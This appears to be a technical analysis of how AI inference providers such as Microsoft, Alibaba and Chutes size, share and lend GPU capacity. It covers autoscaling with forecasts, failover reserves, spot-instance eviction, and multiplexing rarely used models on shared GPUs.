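Gao and colleagues put the time to reload a model and initialize its software at tens of seconds rather than ten minutes, presumably because they already had the machine. Copying the weights takes up only part of the ten minutes. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 140 GB, which a 10-gigabit link can move in about two minutes. Obtaining machines and connecting them to the service probably account for much of the rest.

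The delay makes it hard to choose when to scale. In an example from Jaiswal and colleagues, a copy of a model can process 4,000 tokens per second. If the operator waits to start another copy until demand reaches 4,000, at minute 15, the new copy is ready at minute 20, and customers get slow answers for five minutes. If the operator scales at 3,500 instead, a small burst at minute 25 triggers an unnecessary copy.

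An operator needs enough headroom to cover the most that demand can grow before new capacity arrives. On the smooth Copilot-like wave, halfway up the morning rise, demand grows by 0.3% in one minute, 3% in ten minutes and 32% in two hours. An operator that can add capacity within ten minutes therefore needs little headroom if demand follows the curve. A good forecast can replace most of the headroom for the morning rise. The reserve for bursts has to be running already, as at Runway, because even a one-minute recall is too slow for a peak that lasts a second or two.

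### How SageServe works

Jaiswal and colleagues designed SageServe to run several models in several regions with less idle hardware. They based it on Microsoft's traffic in three US regions, from one week in November 2024 (over 10 million requests) and one week in July 2025.

The design first sorts requests by how long they can wait. Interactive requests, such as those from chatbots or coding tools, need a first token within a limit of between one second and one minute, typically for 95% of requests. The July 2025 data divide these into a fast tier and a normal tier. Non-interactive requests, such as nightly summaries of a company's documents, only have a deadline, for instance 24 hours. The two interactive tiers made up 72% of requests in July 2025, and both followed a daily cycle, while non-interactive requests had no clear cycle.

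A router then sends each interactive request to a region where less than 70% of GPU memory is in use, not counting the space that the model's weights occupy. The 70% threshold comes from Microsoft's production systems. If every region is above it, the router picks the least full one. Within the region, the router sends the request to the copy of the model with the fewest tokens left to process.

Sharing traffic between regions helps because demand is uneven. In July 2025, one model had four times as much fast-tier load in the East as in the West. Sharing didn't help with the daily peak, however, because load rose and fell in all three regions at the same time. Rerouting also takes more compute when the traffic comes from coding agents. In Liu and colleagues' data, a typical call has 68,000 prompt tokens and only 247 output tokens, and within one agent task about 90% of prompt tokens are already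 in the cache. If the router sends a call to a region that doesn't hold the cache, the GPUs there must prefill about ten times as many tokens.

Non-interactive requests wait in a central queue. When a model's memory use in a region falls below 60%, the queue releases one request there, or two if use is below 50%. At first these requests run only when no interactive request is waiting. After ten hours they get the same priority as interactive ones, so they don't miss their deadlines.

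SageServe forecasts demand once an hour with ARIMA, a statistical method that predicts a series from its recent values. For each model and region, it takes the highest token rate expected in the next hour and adds a buffer of 10% of the past hour's non-interactive load. This buffer leaves little room for bursts, and *AGFT* (2025), which analyses both of Azure's trace releases, describes "intense short-term uncertainty" in the load.

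An optimizer turns the forecast into a number of copies. For one model on one type of machine, let n(j) be the number of copies now in region j, δ(j) the change, θ the tokens per second that one copy can handle, and ρ(j, w) the forecast demand in region j during period w. The plan has to satisfy two conditions:

(n(j) + δ(j)) × θ ≥ ε × max over w of ρ(j, w), for every region j

Σⱼ (n(j) + δ(j)) × θ ≥ max over w of Σⱼ ρ(j, w)

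The first condition requires each region to be able to serve a fraction ε of its own peak, and the second requires the regions together to be able to serve the total. Suppose three regions peak at the same time, at 100, 60 and 40 units, and ε is 0.8. The regions need at least 80, 48 and 32 units, or 160 altogether, and the optimizer can place the other 40 in any of them. It minimizes the cost of the machines plus the cost of loading models onto them.

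The last step is deciding when to act on the plan. Jaiswal and colleagues tried three rules:

- **Immediate:** the operator moves to the planned number of copies at the start of the hour.
- **Gradual:** the operator adds copies only when memory use passes 70%, removes them only when it drops below 30%, and stops at the planned number.
- **Gradual with correction:** in the last 20 minutes of the hour, the operator may go beyond the plan if demand is at least five times the forecast, or at most half of it.

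Copies that the plan doesn't need become spot instances, which outside customers rent cheaply on the condition that the operator can take them back. Jaiswal and colleagues write that 25% of a region's instances may be lent out this way during some periods. DeepSeek's 18% also describes capacity that the operator lends out, but the 25% covers only periods when lending is high, so Microsoft's average must be lower than 25%. Jaiswal and colleagues regard the loans as a missed opportunity because the company's own requests are worth more to it than the rent.

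### The claimed savings

The headline claim is a saving of up to 25% in GPU-hours. The baseline is a reactive rule with no forecast, which adds a copy when memory use passes 70% and removes one when it falls below 30%, with at least 15 seconds between changes. These are the results for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter open model, on a busy day in November 2024:

| Scaling rule | Instance-hours | Saving |
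|---|---|---|
| Reactive baseline | 302 | |
| Immediate | 227 | 25% |
| Gradual | 248 | 18% |
| Gradual with correction | 233 | 23% |

The July 2025 trace gave similar savings of 24%, 20% and 23%. The immediate rule used the fewest GPUs, but responses were somewhat slower because it removed copies before demand had fallen. When the researchers added sudden bursts of up to eight times the original traffic, the rule with correction recovered fastest because it was the only one that could exceed the plan.

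All of these savings come from simulations in which Jaiswal and colleagues replayed real requests, using open models such as Bloom and Llama in place of the models in Microsoft's products. The simulator's predictions of how long a batch takes were within 3% of measurements on real GPUs. That supports its estimates of speed but is little evidence of how failed machines or slow cloud software would affect the results. Microsoft's page for *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* also mentions "real runs", but the instance-hour comparisons are simulated. The estimate that SageServe would save about $2.5 million a month is weaker still, because it multiplies one model's savings by three models and four regions, even though two of the four models in an early test had so little traffic that they stayed at the minimum number of copies.

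The claim that latency didn't suffer also needs a qualification. In a test on the July 2025 data, the default scheduler, which treated both interactive tiers alike, missed the latency targets for about 45% of fast-tier requests and 25% of normal-tier requests. The scheduler that helped the fast tier most reduced that tier's misses to 24% but raised the normal tier's to 60%. A real service that missed its targets this often would need more GPUs and would have none to lend. The savings therefore support the claim that forecasting works better than reacting more strongly than the claim that a quarter of a serving fleet is spare.

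Another simulation compared one shared pool with separate pools for interactive and non-interactive requests. With nearly the same latencies, sharing saved 52 instance-hours in one region in one day because work that could wait used GPUs that interactive customers had left idle. An operator with a lot of non-interactive traffic therefore has less night-time capacity to offer others than its interactive load curve suggests.

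### Redundancy

SageServe keeps at least two copies of every model in each region, so that one failed machine doesn't take the model offline there. This minimum applies whatever the forecast, and it is a large part of a small fleet. With three regions, it comes to six copies per model, or 144 instance-hours a day. If the totals for Llama 2 cover all three regions, as the hourly results do, the minimum accounts for 48% of the baseline's 302 instance-hours and 62% of the 233 under the rule with correction.

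Surviving the loss of a whole region takes much more spare capacity. Suppose N equal regions each have capacity C. If one fails, the other N − 1 have to carry everything, so total load can't exceed (N − 1) × C. Spread evenly over all N regions, that load uses at most (N − 1) / N of each region's capacity, which is 50% for two regions, 67% for three and 80% for five. If the regions are unequal, the largest one sets the limit, so an operator with half its capacity in one region can't safely use more than 50% of its total capacity, however many other regions it has.

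SageServe's optimizer doesn't require the fleet to be able to survive the loss of a region. Its second condition requires only that all the regions together can serve the forecast peak. To survive the failure of any one region, the others would have to meet that condition on their own. An operator that added this rule would probably save less than in the simulation.

Broken machines need an allowance of their own. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of machines in working order as

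A = 1 / (1 + r × t)

where r is the number of failures per machine per day and t is the repair time in days. They assume about 4 hours to reset a driver and about 48 hours to replace a GPU. If each machine fails once in 100 days and takes two days to repair, A is 98%, and an operator that needs 100 working machines has to own 102. The 5% rule of thumb is more cautious than this example.

These allowances multiply. The next table combines the regional limit with Chen and colleagues' cap of 85% load, their 5% for repairs, and the peak-to-average ratio of 1.7 from the Microsoft trace:

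| | No regional failover | Five regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional limit at the peak | 100% | 80% | 67% |
| With load capped at 85% after a failure | 85% | 68% | 57% |
| With 5% of machines under repair | 81% | 65% | 54% |
| Average over the day | 48% | 38% | 32% |

A correctly planned three-region fleet could therefore average about 32% utilization. Some operators will drop the 85% cap and accept slower answers during a regional outage, which would raise the average to 37%. Neither Microsoft's traces nor the SageServe paper reports how much AI capacity the company holds for failover or broken hardware, so the table shows what the planning rules imply, not what any operator does.

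The failover reserve shrinks when demand falls. For example, an operator might have three regions of 100 GPUs each and a peak load of 200 GPUs. If load falls to 50 at night, the operator needs 25 GPUs in each region to survive a failure, or 75 in total, and can lend the other 225. At the daily peak, it needs all 300. It can still lend the 100 that are idle then, but if a region fails, it will need them back immediately to serve a third of all requests. If the GPUs on loan are running the same model, the operator can reclaim them in about a minute. If they hold a different model, customers could face around ten minutes of delays or errors. Coding agents would make the first minutes worse, because their caches would be lost with the failed region and the surviving GPUs would have to prefill every prompt from the beginning.

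## Alibaba's shared cluster: reserved, stranded and reclaimed GPUs

Microsoft's traces record customers' requests, but not how many GPUs were available to serve them. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has published a record that includes the GPUs. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of 2025 on one of Alibaba's clusters. The record covers 14 million jobs, with the number of GPUs each one claimed and how busy those GPUs were.

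The cluster, Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), has 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 servers. Eighty-one Alibaba departments rent from it for businesses such as shopping, advertising, logistics and finance. Online inference makes up 54.6% of the workload, offline inference 21.6% and training 19.5%. Most of the rest is interactive sessions in which developers write and test code.

ASI differs from the fleet of a company that sells a language model. Alibaba trains its foundation models on other clusters, so the record excludes its largest training runs. About 70% of the GPU-hours in online inference go to older kinds of model, mainly recommenders and ad-click predictors. Around 60% of the chips come from makers other than NVIDIA; Li and colleagues disguise these makers with names such as XPU-A. Percentages for the whole cluster average over all these models and chips, so the separate figures for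 generative models and particular chips are often more useful.

### Two classes of claim

ASI rents out GPUs in two classes. High-priority jobs cost more and keep their GPUs for as long as they need them. Low-priority jobs, also called spot jobs, cost less but can lose their GPUs to high-priority jobs at any time. Departments run 99.6% of online inference at high priority and 98.6% of offline inference at low priority.

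High-priority jobs claim 68% of the GPUs, and low-priority jobs raise the allocation ratio to 93%. These percentages match a plain average over the cluster's twelve types of GPU. Weighting each type by its share of the fleet gives 69% and 94%, so the choice hardly matters. In GPUs, the published percentages come to:

| Claim | Share of fleet | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority jobs | 68% | 105,700 |
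| Low-priority jobs | 25% | 38,900 |
| None | 7% | 10,900 |

SpotGPU, the system that schedules low-priority jobs, probably added less than the 25 percentage points that Li and colleagues credit to it. Their figures of 68% and 93% describe the same six months, with no earlier period for comparison. The difference between them is the amount of interruptible work on the cluster. Without a cheaper class, some departments would have dropped their offline work, but others would have paid full price to run it.

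It is also a rough number. On H20s (another NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market), the allocation ratios imply that low-priority jobs hold 19% of the claimed GPUs, while a separate breakdown of GPU-hours puts their share at 41%. On H800s, the two figures are 37% and 69%.

The room for low-priority work varies a lot between chips:

| GPU | High-priority jobs only | Both classes |
|---|---|---|
| A10 | 87% | 97% |
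| H20 | 77% | 95% |
| A100 | 70% | 81% |
| H800 | 55% | 87% |
| XPU-A | 43% | 90% |

XPU-A makes up 20% of the fleet. High-priority jobs leave about 17,700 of these chips unclaimed, more than a third of all the GPUs they leave unclaimed on ASI. On paper, the XPU-A has more compute than the H20 and twice the memory, but it initially ran generative models at only 80% of the H20's speed because standard software did not suit its hardware. After Alibaba's engineers rewrote parts of that software, high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many XPU-As. A good part of ASI's spare capacity therefore existed because customers did not want this chip, and it began to shrink once the chip worked better.

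The 68% also includes idle GPUs. Users told Li and colleagues that they reserve extra GPUs to cover daily peaks, failover and special events. Like separate queues for separate models, 81 separate reserves tie up more GPUs than one shared reserve would.

### GPUs that no waiting job can use

Over 99% of jobs on ASI specify an exact GPU model, compared with 6% in an earlier study of a 2020 cluster, so an idle L20 can't be used for a job waiting for an H20. Even a free GPU of the right model may be unusable for the next job because of constraints in its server or network.

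In the simplest case, a job takes two GPUs in an eight-GPU server. The other six are free, but a job that needs eight in the same server can't use them.

A shortage of CPU cores can also leave GPUs unusable, though less visibly, because every job needs cores to prepare data for its GPUs. An H20 server may have eight GPUs and 192 cores. Four jobs that each take one GPU and 48 cores would use up all the cores and leave four GPUs that no job can use. Alibaba also fills spare cores with jobs that need no GPU. On 80% of servers, these jobs use more cores than the GPU jobs do, which may well add to the shortage.

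Li and colleagues counted how many of the cluster's idle GPUs were unable to satisfy requests of different shapes:

| Request | Idle GPUs that can't satisfy it | Share of idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 8 cores | 1,000 | 5% |
| 4 GPUs, 32 cores | 3,000 | 11% |
| 8 GPUs, 64 cores | 5,000 | 17% |
| 8 GPUs, 96 cores | 7,000 | 22% |
| 8 GPUs, 128 cores | 9,000 | 28% |

Leftover GPUs are the main obstacle in the second and third rows, and a lack of cores in the first and last. Partly filled GPUs, the focus of earlier research on fragmentation, contribute almost nothing because jobs that share a GPU account for only 2% of the GPUs requested.

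The last row means that 72% of the idle GPUs could have taken even the most demanding of these requests. Stranding within servers wastes capacity, but it accounts for only a minority of the idle GPUs. The 9,000 GPUs are about 6% of the fleet.

The count also implies that about 32,000 GPUs, or 21% of the fleet, were idle, which is three times what a 93% allocation ratio would leave. Either the snapshot was taken when demand was low or it includes some GPUs running low-priority jobs as available. The percentages are safer to use than the absolute numbers.

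Jobs that span many servers face a further constraint. ASI connects 32 to 64 servers, or roughly 256 to 512 GPUs of one model, to each access switch. Traffic between GPUs under different access switches has to pass through another layer of the network, which has less bandwidth. Users with very large models therefore often demand that all their GPUs sit under one switch. To see what this costs, Li and colleagues calculated how many jobs of 128 GPUs, with 12 cores per GPU, the cluster could accept with and without the rule:

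| GPU | Jobs that fit across switches | Jobs that fit under one switch each |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 |

For jobs of 256 GPUs under one switch, the numbers fall to 4 on H20s, 31 on XPU-As and zero on the other two chips, so most of the room is again on the unpopular XPU-As.

A request for 128 GPUs is close to what a large serving system needs, since one of DeepSeek's decode units has 144. On ASI, however, the median request for a generative job is four GPUs. Among online services that run Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, models with up to 30 billion parameters use 61% of the GPU-hours, and those above 100 billion use 4%. The rule would therefore affect few of ASI's current services, but it could stop an operator from lending scattered GPUs to someone who wants to run a frontier model on them.

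The benefit of the rule depends on the job. In Alibaba's benchmark, an operation in which all GPUs combine their results had 27% more bandwidth under one switch. A job that spends a fifth of its time on such exchanges, and can't overlap them with computation, would run about 5% slower if it were spread over several switches. Allowing jobs to spread this way would let the cluster accept 15 more jobs of 128 H20s each, or 1,920 GPUs in total. Users could therefore choose to avoid much of the loss to network locality, at least for jobs that communicate little.

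GPUs can be stranded even while tasks wait in long queues. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFS*, analysed a smaller Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. Tasks that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, even though a quarter of the A100s and nearly a third of the H800s were unallocated. On ASI in 2025, the median wait was one second, and 90% of high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds.

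### Making room

Alibaba recovers some stranded GPUs by moving jobs while they run. Its algorithm for this, iterative partitioned consolidation (IPC), is designed to empty as many servers as possible so that large jobs can use entire servers.

A direct move is often impossible. Suppose server A runs only a two-GPU job, while servers B and C have one free GPU each. Neither can take the job. If IPC first moves a one-GPU job from B to C, B has room for A's job, and moving it there empties A. IPC searches for chains of up to three moves like this. It splits the cluster at random into groups of 500 servers and works on all the groups at once, starting with the servers that are easiest to empty. It repeats the process for up to five rounds. When it moves a service, it starts the new copy before it stops the old one.

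Users have marked 40% of tasks as too important to move, so IPC leaves them in place. It also looks for a good plan rather than the best one, because an exact solver took two days for just 100 servers, while IPC produces a plan in under two minutes. In a replay of two months of records, it reduced the number of partly used servers by 20.2%. Packing jobs together puts more of the idle GPUs on the same server, but their total number stays the same.

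A second algorithm places large new jobs under as few access switches as possible. It measures how scattered a placement is by its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the job's GPUs under switch i. A job entirely under one switch has an entropy of 0. If 128 GPUs are split 96 to 32, the entropy is 0.56, and with an even split it is 0.69. The algorithm adds switches one at a time and always takes the one that keeps H lowest. Li and colleagues give no estimate of how much this saves.

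### Standby: lending a reserved GPU

Packing can't help with a GPU that a department has reserved but doesn't need overnight. For these, SpotGPU has a mechanism named Standby, which works as follows:

1. The department labels a high-priority task as Standby for a period it chooses and receives a rebate.
2. SpotGPU stops sending requests to the task and replaces its main program with a command that does nothing. This frees the GPUs and CPU cores, but the task's container (the package of software around the program) stays in place.
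3. A low-priority job starts on the free GPUs.
4. When the high-priority task has to return, SpotGPU sends the low-priority job a signal to stop. The job has up to 60 seconds to save its work and shut down, after which SpotGPU kills it.
5. SpotGPU restores the original program, which can start without waiting for a new server or downloading its software again.

The fourth step takes 13 seconds on average and at most 48 seconds in 95% of cases. Fewer than 5% of evictions end with SpotGPU killing the job.

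These times cover only the wait until the GPU is free. The returning service must then load its model, which Gao and colleagues estimate adds tens of seconds, so a customer would often wait about a minute. A large service can take longer than the average suggests because it has to wait for its slowest eviction. If it returns to ten servers and the evictions are independent, the chance that all ten finish within 48 seconds is 60%. Standby therefore suits a return the department can schedule, such as the one before the morning rise, but not a sudden burst.

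Standby capacity surges around midnight to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour, so the number of GPUs depends on the interval each point covers, which is unclear from the chart's label, "Standby GPU hour". The chart's other axis is in hours, so one-hour intervals are the most natural reading. In that case, about 10,000 GPUs were on standby at once, which is 6.4% of the fleet, or 9.5% of the GPUs that high-priority jobs claim. If each point covered four hours, the number would be only 2,500 GPUs.

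Even the higher reading is small compared with DeepSeek's, which moved an average of 18% of its peak serving allocation to other work. The 6.4% is a midnight peak, so the average over the day must be lower. Low-priority jobs hold about 38,900 GPUs, and Standby could supply at most a quarter of these at the midnight peak, so most of ASI's low-priority capacity comes from GPUs that no high-priority job had claimed.

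Low-priority jobs filled 90% of the standby hours on average, so supply seems to have been the limit rather than demand, at least at the discounted price. DeepSeek can decide for its whole fleet when to close serving units, but each department at Alibaba has to judge whether the rebate is worth the risk of slow service in the morning. Standby hours therefore measure how much capacity departments were willing to release, and they may have been able to safely release more.

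SpotGPU also evicts low-priority jobs when a new high-priority job arrives and no suitable GPUs are free. It picks the victims by the work they would lose. For a job on G GPUs that last saved its progress at time t₀, the cost of an eviction at time t is

G × (t − t₀)

SpotGPU adds up the GPU time that evictions would waste on each server that could host the new job, and chooses the server with the smallest total. Suppose the new job needs four GPUs. Server A runs a four-GPU job that last saved its progress 50 minutes ago, so evicting it would waste 200 GPU-minutes. Server B runs two jobs on two GPUs each, which last saved 10 and 30 minutes ago, so evicting both would waste 20 + 60 = 80 GPU-minutes. SpotGPU therefore evicts the two jobs on server B.

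The scheduler also tries to avoid evictions. When several servers could take a job, it prefers the fullest one, then one that runs jobs of the same class. It breaks any remaining tie by sending a low-priority job to the server with the fewest past evictions. Compared with a version that ignored job classes and past evictions and picked jobs to evict at random, this scheduler cut the completion time of low-priority tasks by 24% without affecting high-priority tasks.

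### How long a borrowed GPU lasts

For anyone running work on borrowed GPUs, how often evictions happen matters more than how fast they happen. Duan and colleagues measured the eviction rate on their 10,365-GPU cluster, defining it as the number of times low-priority tasks lose their GPUs divided by the number of times they run. Between 10:00 and 12:00, the rate reached 93.53% in the worst of four weeks and 80.19% in another. It was as low as 2.31% off-peak and averaged about 49.5%.

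If a task can't save its progress and every run has the same probability e of being evicted, it needs an average of 1 / (1 − e) runs to finish. That is about 15 runs at an eviction rate of 93.53%, about two at 49.5%, and barely more than one at 2.31%. A task that saves its progress every 30 minutes loses an average of only 15 minutes of work per eviction, plus the time it waits for another GPU.

In 68.3% of evictions, high-priority tasks were claiming GPUs that their departments had already reserved. The cluster had lent out these GPUs without allowing for the departments needing them back at ten in the morning.

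Duan and colleagues designed GFS to prevent this. It forecasts the high-priority demand of each organization that uses the cluster and sets a limit on low-priority work every five minutes. In simplified form, the limit is the smaller of two numbers: the GPUs that are idle or already on loan for the required time, and

η × (C − Σ Dₒ)

Here C is the number of GPUs in the cluster. Dₒ is a forecast of organization o's peak GPU demand over the next few hours, set high enough that actual demand should exceed it only about one time in ten. If these forecasts add up to more than C, GFS lends nothing. Adding them up is conservative because the organizations are unlikely to reach their peaks at the same time. The factor η starts at 1. GFS lowers it when evictions are frequent and raises it when evictions are rare but low-priority tasks wait for more than an hour.

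Duan and colleagues tested the forecast in simulation by replaying tasks from a cluster of 2,296 A100s, with twice the original number of low-priority submissions. When the scheduler instead reserved GPUs to match each organization's peak from the previous week, as Alibaba had done in production, low-priority tasks waited nearly three hours on average and the eviction rate was 8.1%. With the forecast, the average wait fell to under ten minutes and the eviction rate to 1.2%. High-priority tasks waited just under half a minute in both cases.

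Waiting time also depends on how long GFS guarantees a GPU to a low-priority task. These tasks waited about nine minutes with a guarantee of one or two hours and 52 minutes with a guarantee of four, because GFS could lend only the GPUs predicted to stay free for that long. Low-priority work that fits into an hour or two can therefore use noticeably more capacity.

The production results are harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues report that eviction rates fell below 10% on every type of GPU after Alibaba deployed GFS, but they date this result to October 2024, the same month as the eviction rates of up to 93.53%, and apparently for the same cluster. They also give conflicting allocation rates for A10s, 84.6% in one place and 98.7% in another. One of the dates is probably wrong, and the high eviction rates most likely describe the cluster before GFS, when it lent out a fixed quota. Those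 rates are more useful for showing the risk of careless lending than for estimating what borrowers on ASI faced in 2025. For ASI in that year, Li and colleagues report only the speed of evictions.

The same study suggests that clusters are not always quieter at night. Only one of three A100 clusters, with about 2,000 GPUs and an allocation rate of 68.5%, had clearly more idle GPUs in the early morning. The other two had higher allocation that followed the time of day less closely, but some of their servers stood idle all week. A low-priority job could have run on one of those servers for days, provided that nobody was holding the server in reserve.

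### Claimed GPUs with little to do

An allocation ratio of 93% leaves open how much work the claimed GPUs do. On ASI, the median compute utilization of online inference is 6%, and the median use of GPU memory is 30%. The averages hide two very different groups:

| Online inference | GPU memory in use | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Generative models | 94% | 5% |
| Older kinds of model | 20% | 6% |

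Li and colleagues attribute the low utilization in the first row to generative models filling the GPU's memory and leaving its processing units idle. As the opening section showed, a GPU busy with decode can show low utilization and still have no room for another customer. Whether that applies here depends on what the counter measures, and Li and colleagues describe it only as "GPU SM utilization", sampled every 20 seconds.

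If the counter measures the share of time the GPU is active, a generative model with a reading of 5% has no work 95% of the time. If it measures SM activity, 5% is still very low, since the H100 that Recasens and colleagues filled with requests to Llama-2-13B showed 77% during decode. Only a counter of arithmetic or instruction throughput would give around 5% on a GPU that is close to full. Li and colleagues name NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring library, as an example of how they collect their data, and its standard utilization figure is the share of time the GPU is active. So most of these GPUs were probably waiting for requests. Chips from other makers have their own counters, which may not be comparable.

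Serving software for language models commonly sets aside most of a GPU's memory for the KV cache at startup, before any request arrives. A model that nobody uses can therefore occupy as much memory as one serving hundreds of people, so the 94% figure for memory doesn't show how busy the GPUs were.

The same study reports a median compute utilization of 26% for Qwen, one of the three most popular models in online inference on ASI, compared with 5% for generative models as a group. Both figures can be true if many of the other generative tasks are nearly idle. Suppose that Qwen accounts for half of the generative tasks and that a fifth of the Qwen tasks run at 5% or less. The group median is then 5% if four fifths of the other generative tasks also run at 5% or less. Those others include image and video generators, and probably many models that a department has deployed and hardly uses. The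 two medians may also differ in what they count. A median over tasks gives a test deployment on one GPU the same weight as a service on hundreds.

For a company with a few heavily used language models, 26% is the better guide of the two. If the counter measures the share of time a GPU is active, even Qwen's GPUs were idle about three quarters of the time at the median. Departments could release some of that time through Standby, but only where the gaps last for hours. Shorter gaps are usable only if a second job shares the GPU while the service stays loaded. Alibaba's users rarely allow this, but Tencent has tried it on a larger scale.

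The compute utilization of offline inference, a type of low-priority work, drops sharply at the weekend, probably because fewer people are at work to submit evaluations and data-generation jobs. GPUs that SpotGPU has filled with low-priority work count as claimed on a Sunday, even if that work is barely running.

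## Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace and Chutes: GPUs held for rarely used models

Many of the generative models on Alibaba's shared cluster were probably loaded but had hardly any requests to answer. This idleness is worst on platforms that offer hundreds or thousands of models. A model can't answer until its weights are in GPU memory, and loading them can take minutes, so the operator often keeps a model loaded even if few customers use it. A model that receives one request an hour and takes 17 seconds to answer it uses its GPUs 0.5% of the time.

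### What the rare models hold

Alibaba Cloud Model Studio is a marketplace where outside customers pay to use models through an API. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, counted the requests and GPUs for 779 of its models. The published percentages come to:

| | Models | Requests | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used | 733 (94.1%) | 2.3 million (1.35%) | 5,300 (17.7%) |
| Popular | 46 (5.9%) | 165 million (98.65%) | 24,700 (82.3%) |

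A GPU that served a popular model handled about 16 times as many requests as one that served a rare model. This ratio is more reliable than the absolute rates because it's unclear what period the request count covers. Slides by Xiang and colleagues give the period as one hour, which would mean that each GPU holding a rare model received one request every 8.5 seconds. But the paper reports an average of 0.037 requests per second for each rare model, and at that rate 733 models would need 23 hours to receive 2.3 million requests. If the count covers a day, each of these GPUs received one request every three and a half minutes.

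The rarely used models also had about seven GPUs each. Some need several GPUs to fit their weights, but many must have had more than one copy.

### Switching models in the middle of an answer

The simplest way to share a GPU is to keep several models in its memory at once. The weights of Model Studio's models average 25.1 GB, so an 80 GB GPU has room for only two or three.

Another method keeps the weights in the server's ordinary memory, which can hold dozens of models, and moves a model to a GPU when a request arrives. The GPU stays with that model until the answer is complete, so the operator needs a GPU for every model that is currently answering someone. If M models each receive λ requests per second at random, and an answer takes T seconds on average, the expected number of active models is

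M × (1 − e^(−λT))

where e^(−λT) is the probability that a model has no request in progress. For the rare models, λ is 0.037 and T is 16.79 seconds, so about 46 of every 100 models are active at any moment. Those 100 models receive fewer than four requests per second between them, yet they need around 46 GPUs.

Aegaeon, the system that Xiang and colleagues built, gets below this number by switching models partway through an answer. GPUs often generate tokens faster than the latency target requires. If a token takes 25 milliseconds and the target allows 100, the GPU gets 75 milliseconds ahead with every token. Aegaeon can hold the extra tokens and release them at a steady pace while the GPU works for another model. It proceeds as follows:

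1. One group of GPUs handles only prefill. Each of these GPUs groups waiting requests by model, up to eight at a time, so that it switches less often.
2. A second group handles decode. Each decode GPU gives its models turns of up to four seconds.
3. At the end of a turn, Aegaeon moves the KV cache to the server's memory and brings in the next model's weights and cache. That model continues from the token where it stopped.

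Xiang and colleagues give an example in which three models share a GPU and switching between them takes a total of three seconds per round. Each model runs for three seconds and generates 120 tokens, so a round takes 3 × 3 + 3 = 12 seconds. Releasing those 120 tokens to the reader at one every 100 milliseconds also takes 12 seconds, so no reader notices a pause.

The example also shows the limit of the method. If k models share a GPU, each for q seconds per round, and the switches take c seconds per round, the tokens last long enough only if

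(q / t) × d ≥ kq + c

where t is the time a token takes and d is the time the target allows. Rearranged, this is q × (d/t − k) ≥ c, so k has to be smaller than d/t, however long the turns are. With 25-millisecond tokens and a 100-millisecond target, at most three models can be answering on one GPU. With a 50-millisecond target, two active models can't share a GPU at all.

In a test on 16 H800 GPUs, Aegaeon served 70 models that each received one request every ten seconds. It met at least 90% of the token deadlines, which were 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each token after that. This works out to 4.4 models per GPU. Xiang and colleagues report seven because they count only the ten GPUs used for decoding and leave out the six used for prefill. When they cut the targets to 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon did no better than a system that permanently keeps two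 models on each GPU.

Switching models frequently also requires each switch to be fast. Starting a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch took up to 26.9 seconds, and loading weights accounted for less than half of that. Aegaeon keeps the serving software running and replaces only the weights and the KV cache, which takes less than a second. In about half of the switches, the next model's weights were already on the GPU, so there was almost no delay.

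### From 1,192 GPUs to 213

Alibaba Cloud deployed Aegaeon for 47 models, which cut the number of H20 GPUs serving them from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%. News coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, led with the percentage, which is easy to mistake for a company-wide saving. The original 1,192 GPUs equal about 4% of the 30,000 in Model Studio's count, and the 979 freed equal 3.3%. If the same reduction were possible for every rarely used model, it would free around 4,400 GPUs, or 14.5% of the total. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says that Aegaeon's core technologies are already deployed in Model Studio, but this doesn't mean that GPU use fell by 82% for popular models.

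Much of the saving seems to come from keeping fewer copies. Of the 47 models, 28 fit on one GPU and 19 need four, so one copy of each takes 28 + 19 × 4 = 104 GPUs. Alibaba Cloud had more than 11 times that number before the change and now has 213, enough to hold two copies of every model permanently without switching. Xiang and colleagues explain that both totals include redundant GPUs for peak loads and failures. The 82% saving therefore largely reflects replacing 47 separate reserves with one shared reserve. An operator that keeps only one or two copies of each rare model would save much less.

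GPU utilization rose from an average of between 13.3% and 33.9%, depending on the model's load, to 48.1%. Xiang and colleagues saw no missed latency targets over the 70 hours of measurement. They don't name the utilization counter, but it may measure the share of time a GPU is active. The equivalent of at least 159 GPUs was busy before the change (13.3% of 1,192), compared with 102 afterwards (48.1% of 213), so total busy time fell by at least a third if traffic stayed the same. Such a counter could show that drop because two requests for the same model keep two GPUs active if they go to separate copies, but only one if they share a batch.

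### A year of requests at Chutes

Chutes runs public models, such as DeepSeek's, and private models that its customers upload. The trace that Nixon and colleagues published covers the company's text requests from April 2025 to April 2026. They call the platform CompanyX, but the data repository carries Chutes' name. In that year, 314,970 users sent 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models, 5,252 of them private.

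All year, demand was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. Daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026. An operator that had bought enough GPUs for the autumn would have had some free for months afterwards, even at the busiest time of day. Such spare capacity is much more useful for long jobs than GPUs that are free only at night, but few operators would plan to have it.

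Most of the models received little traffic. The number in use on a given day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before falling back, and 400 is 4% of the models in the trace. Requests to most models also came in bursts, and busy and quiet periods tended to last. This helps an operator decide when to unload a model, since one that has gone quiet will probably stay quiet for a while.

Chutes seems to start and stop copies of models constantly. The trace contains 875,921 serving instances, or running copies. If every new copy gets its own identifier, Chutes started about 2,400 a day, and the average copy answered around 7,000 requests.

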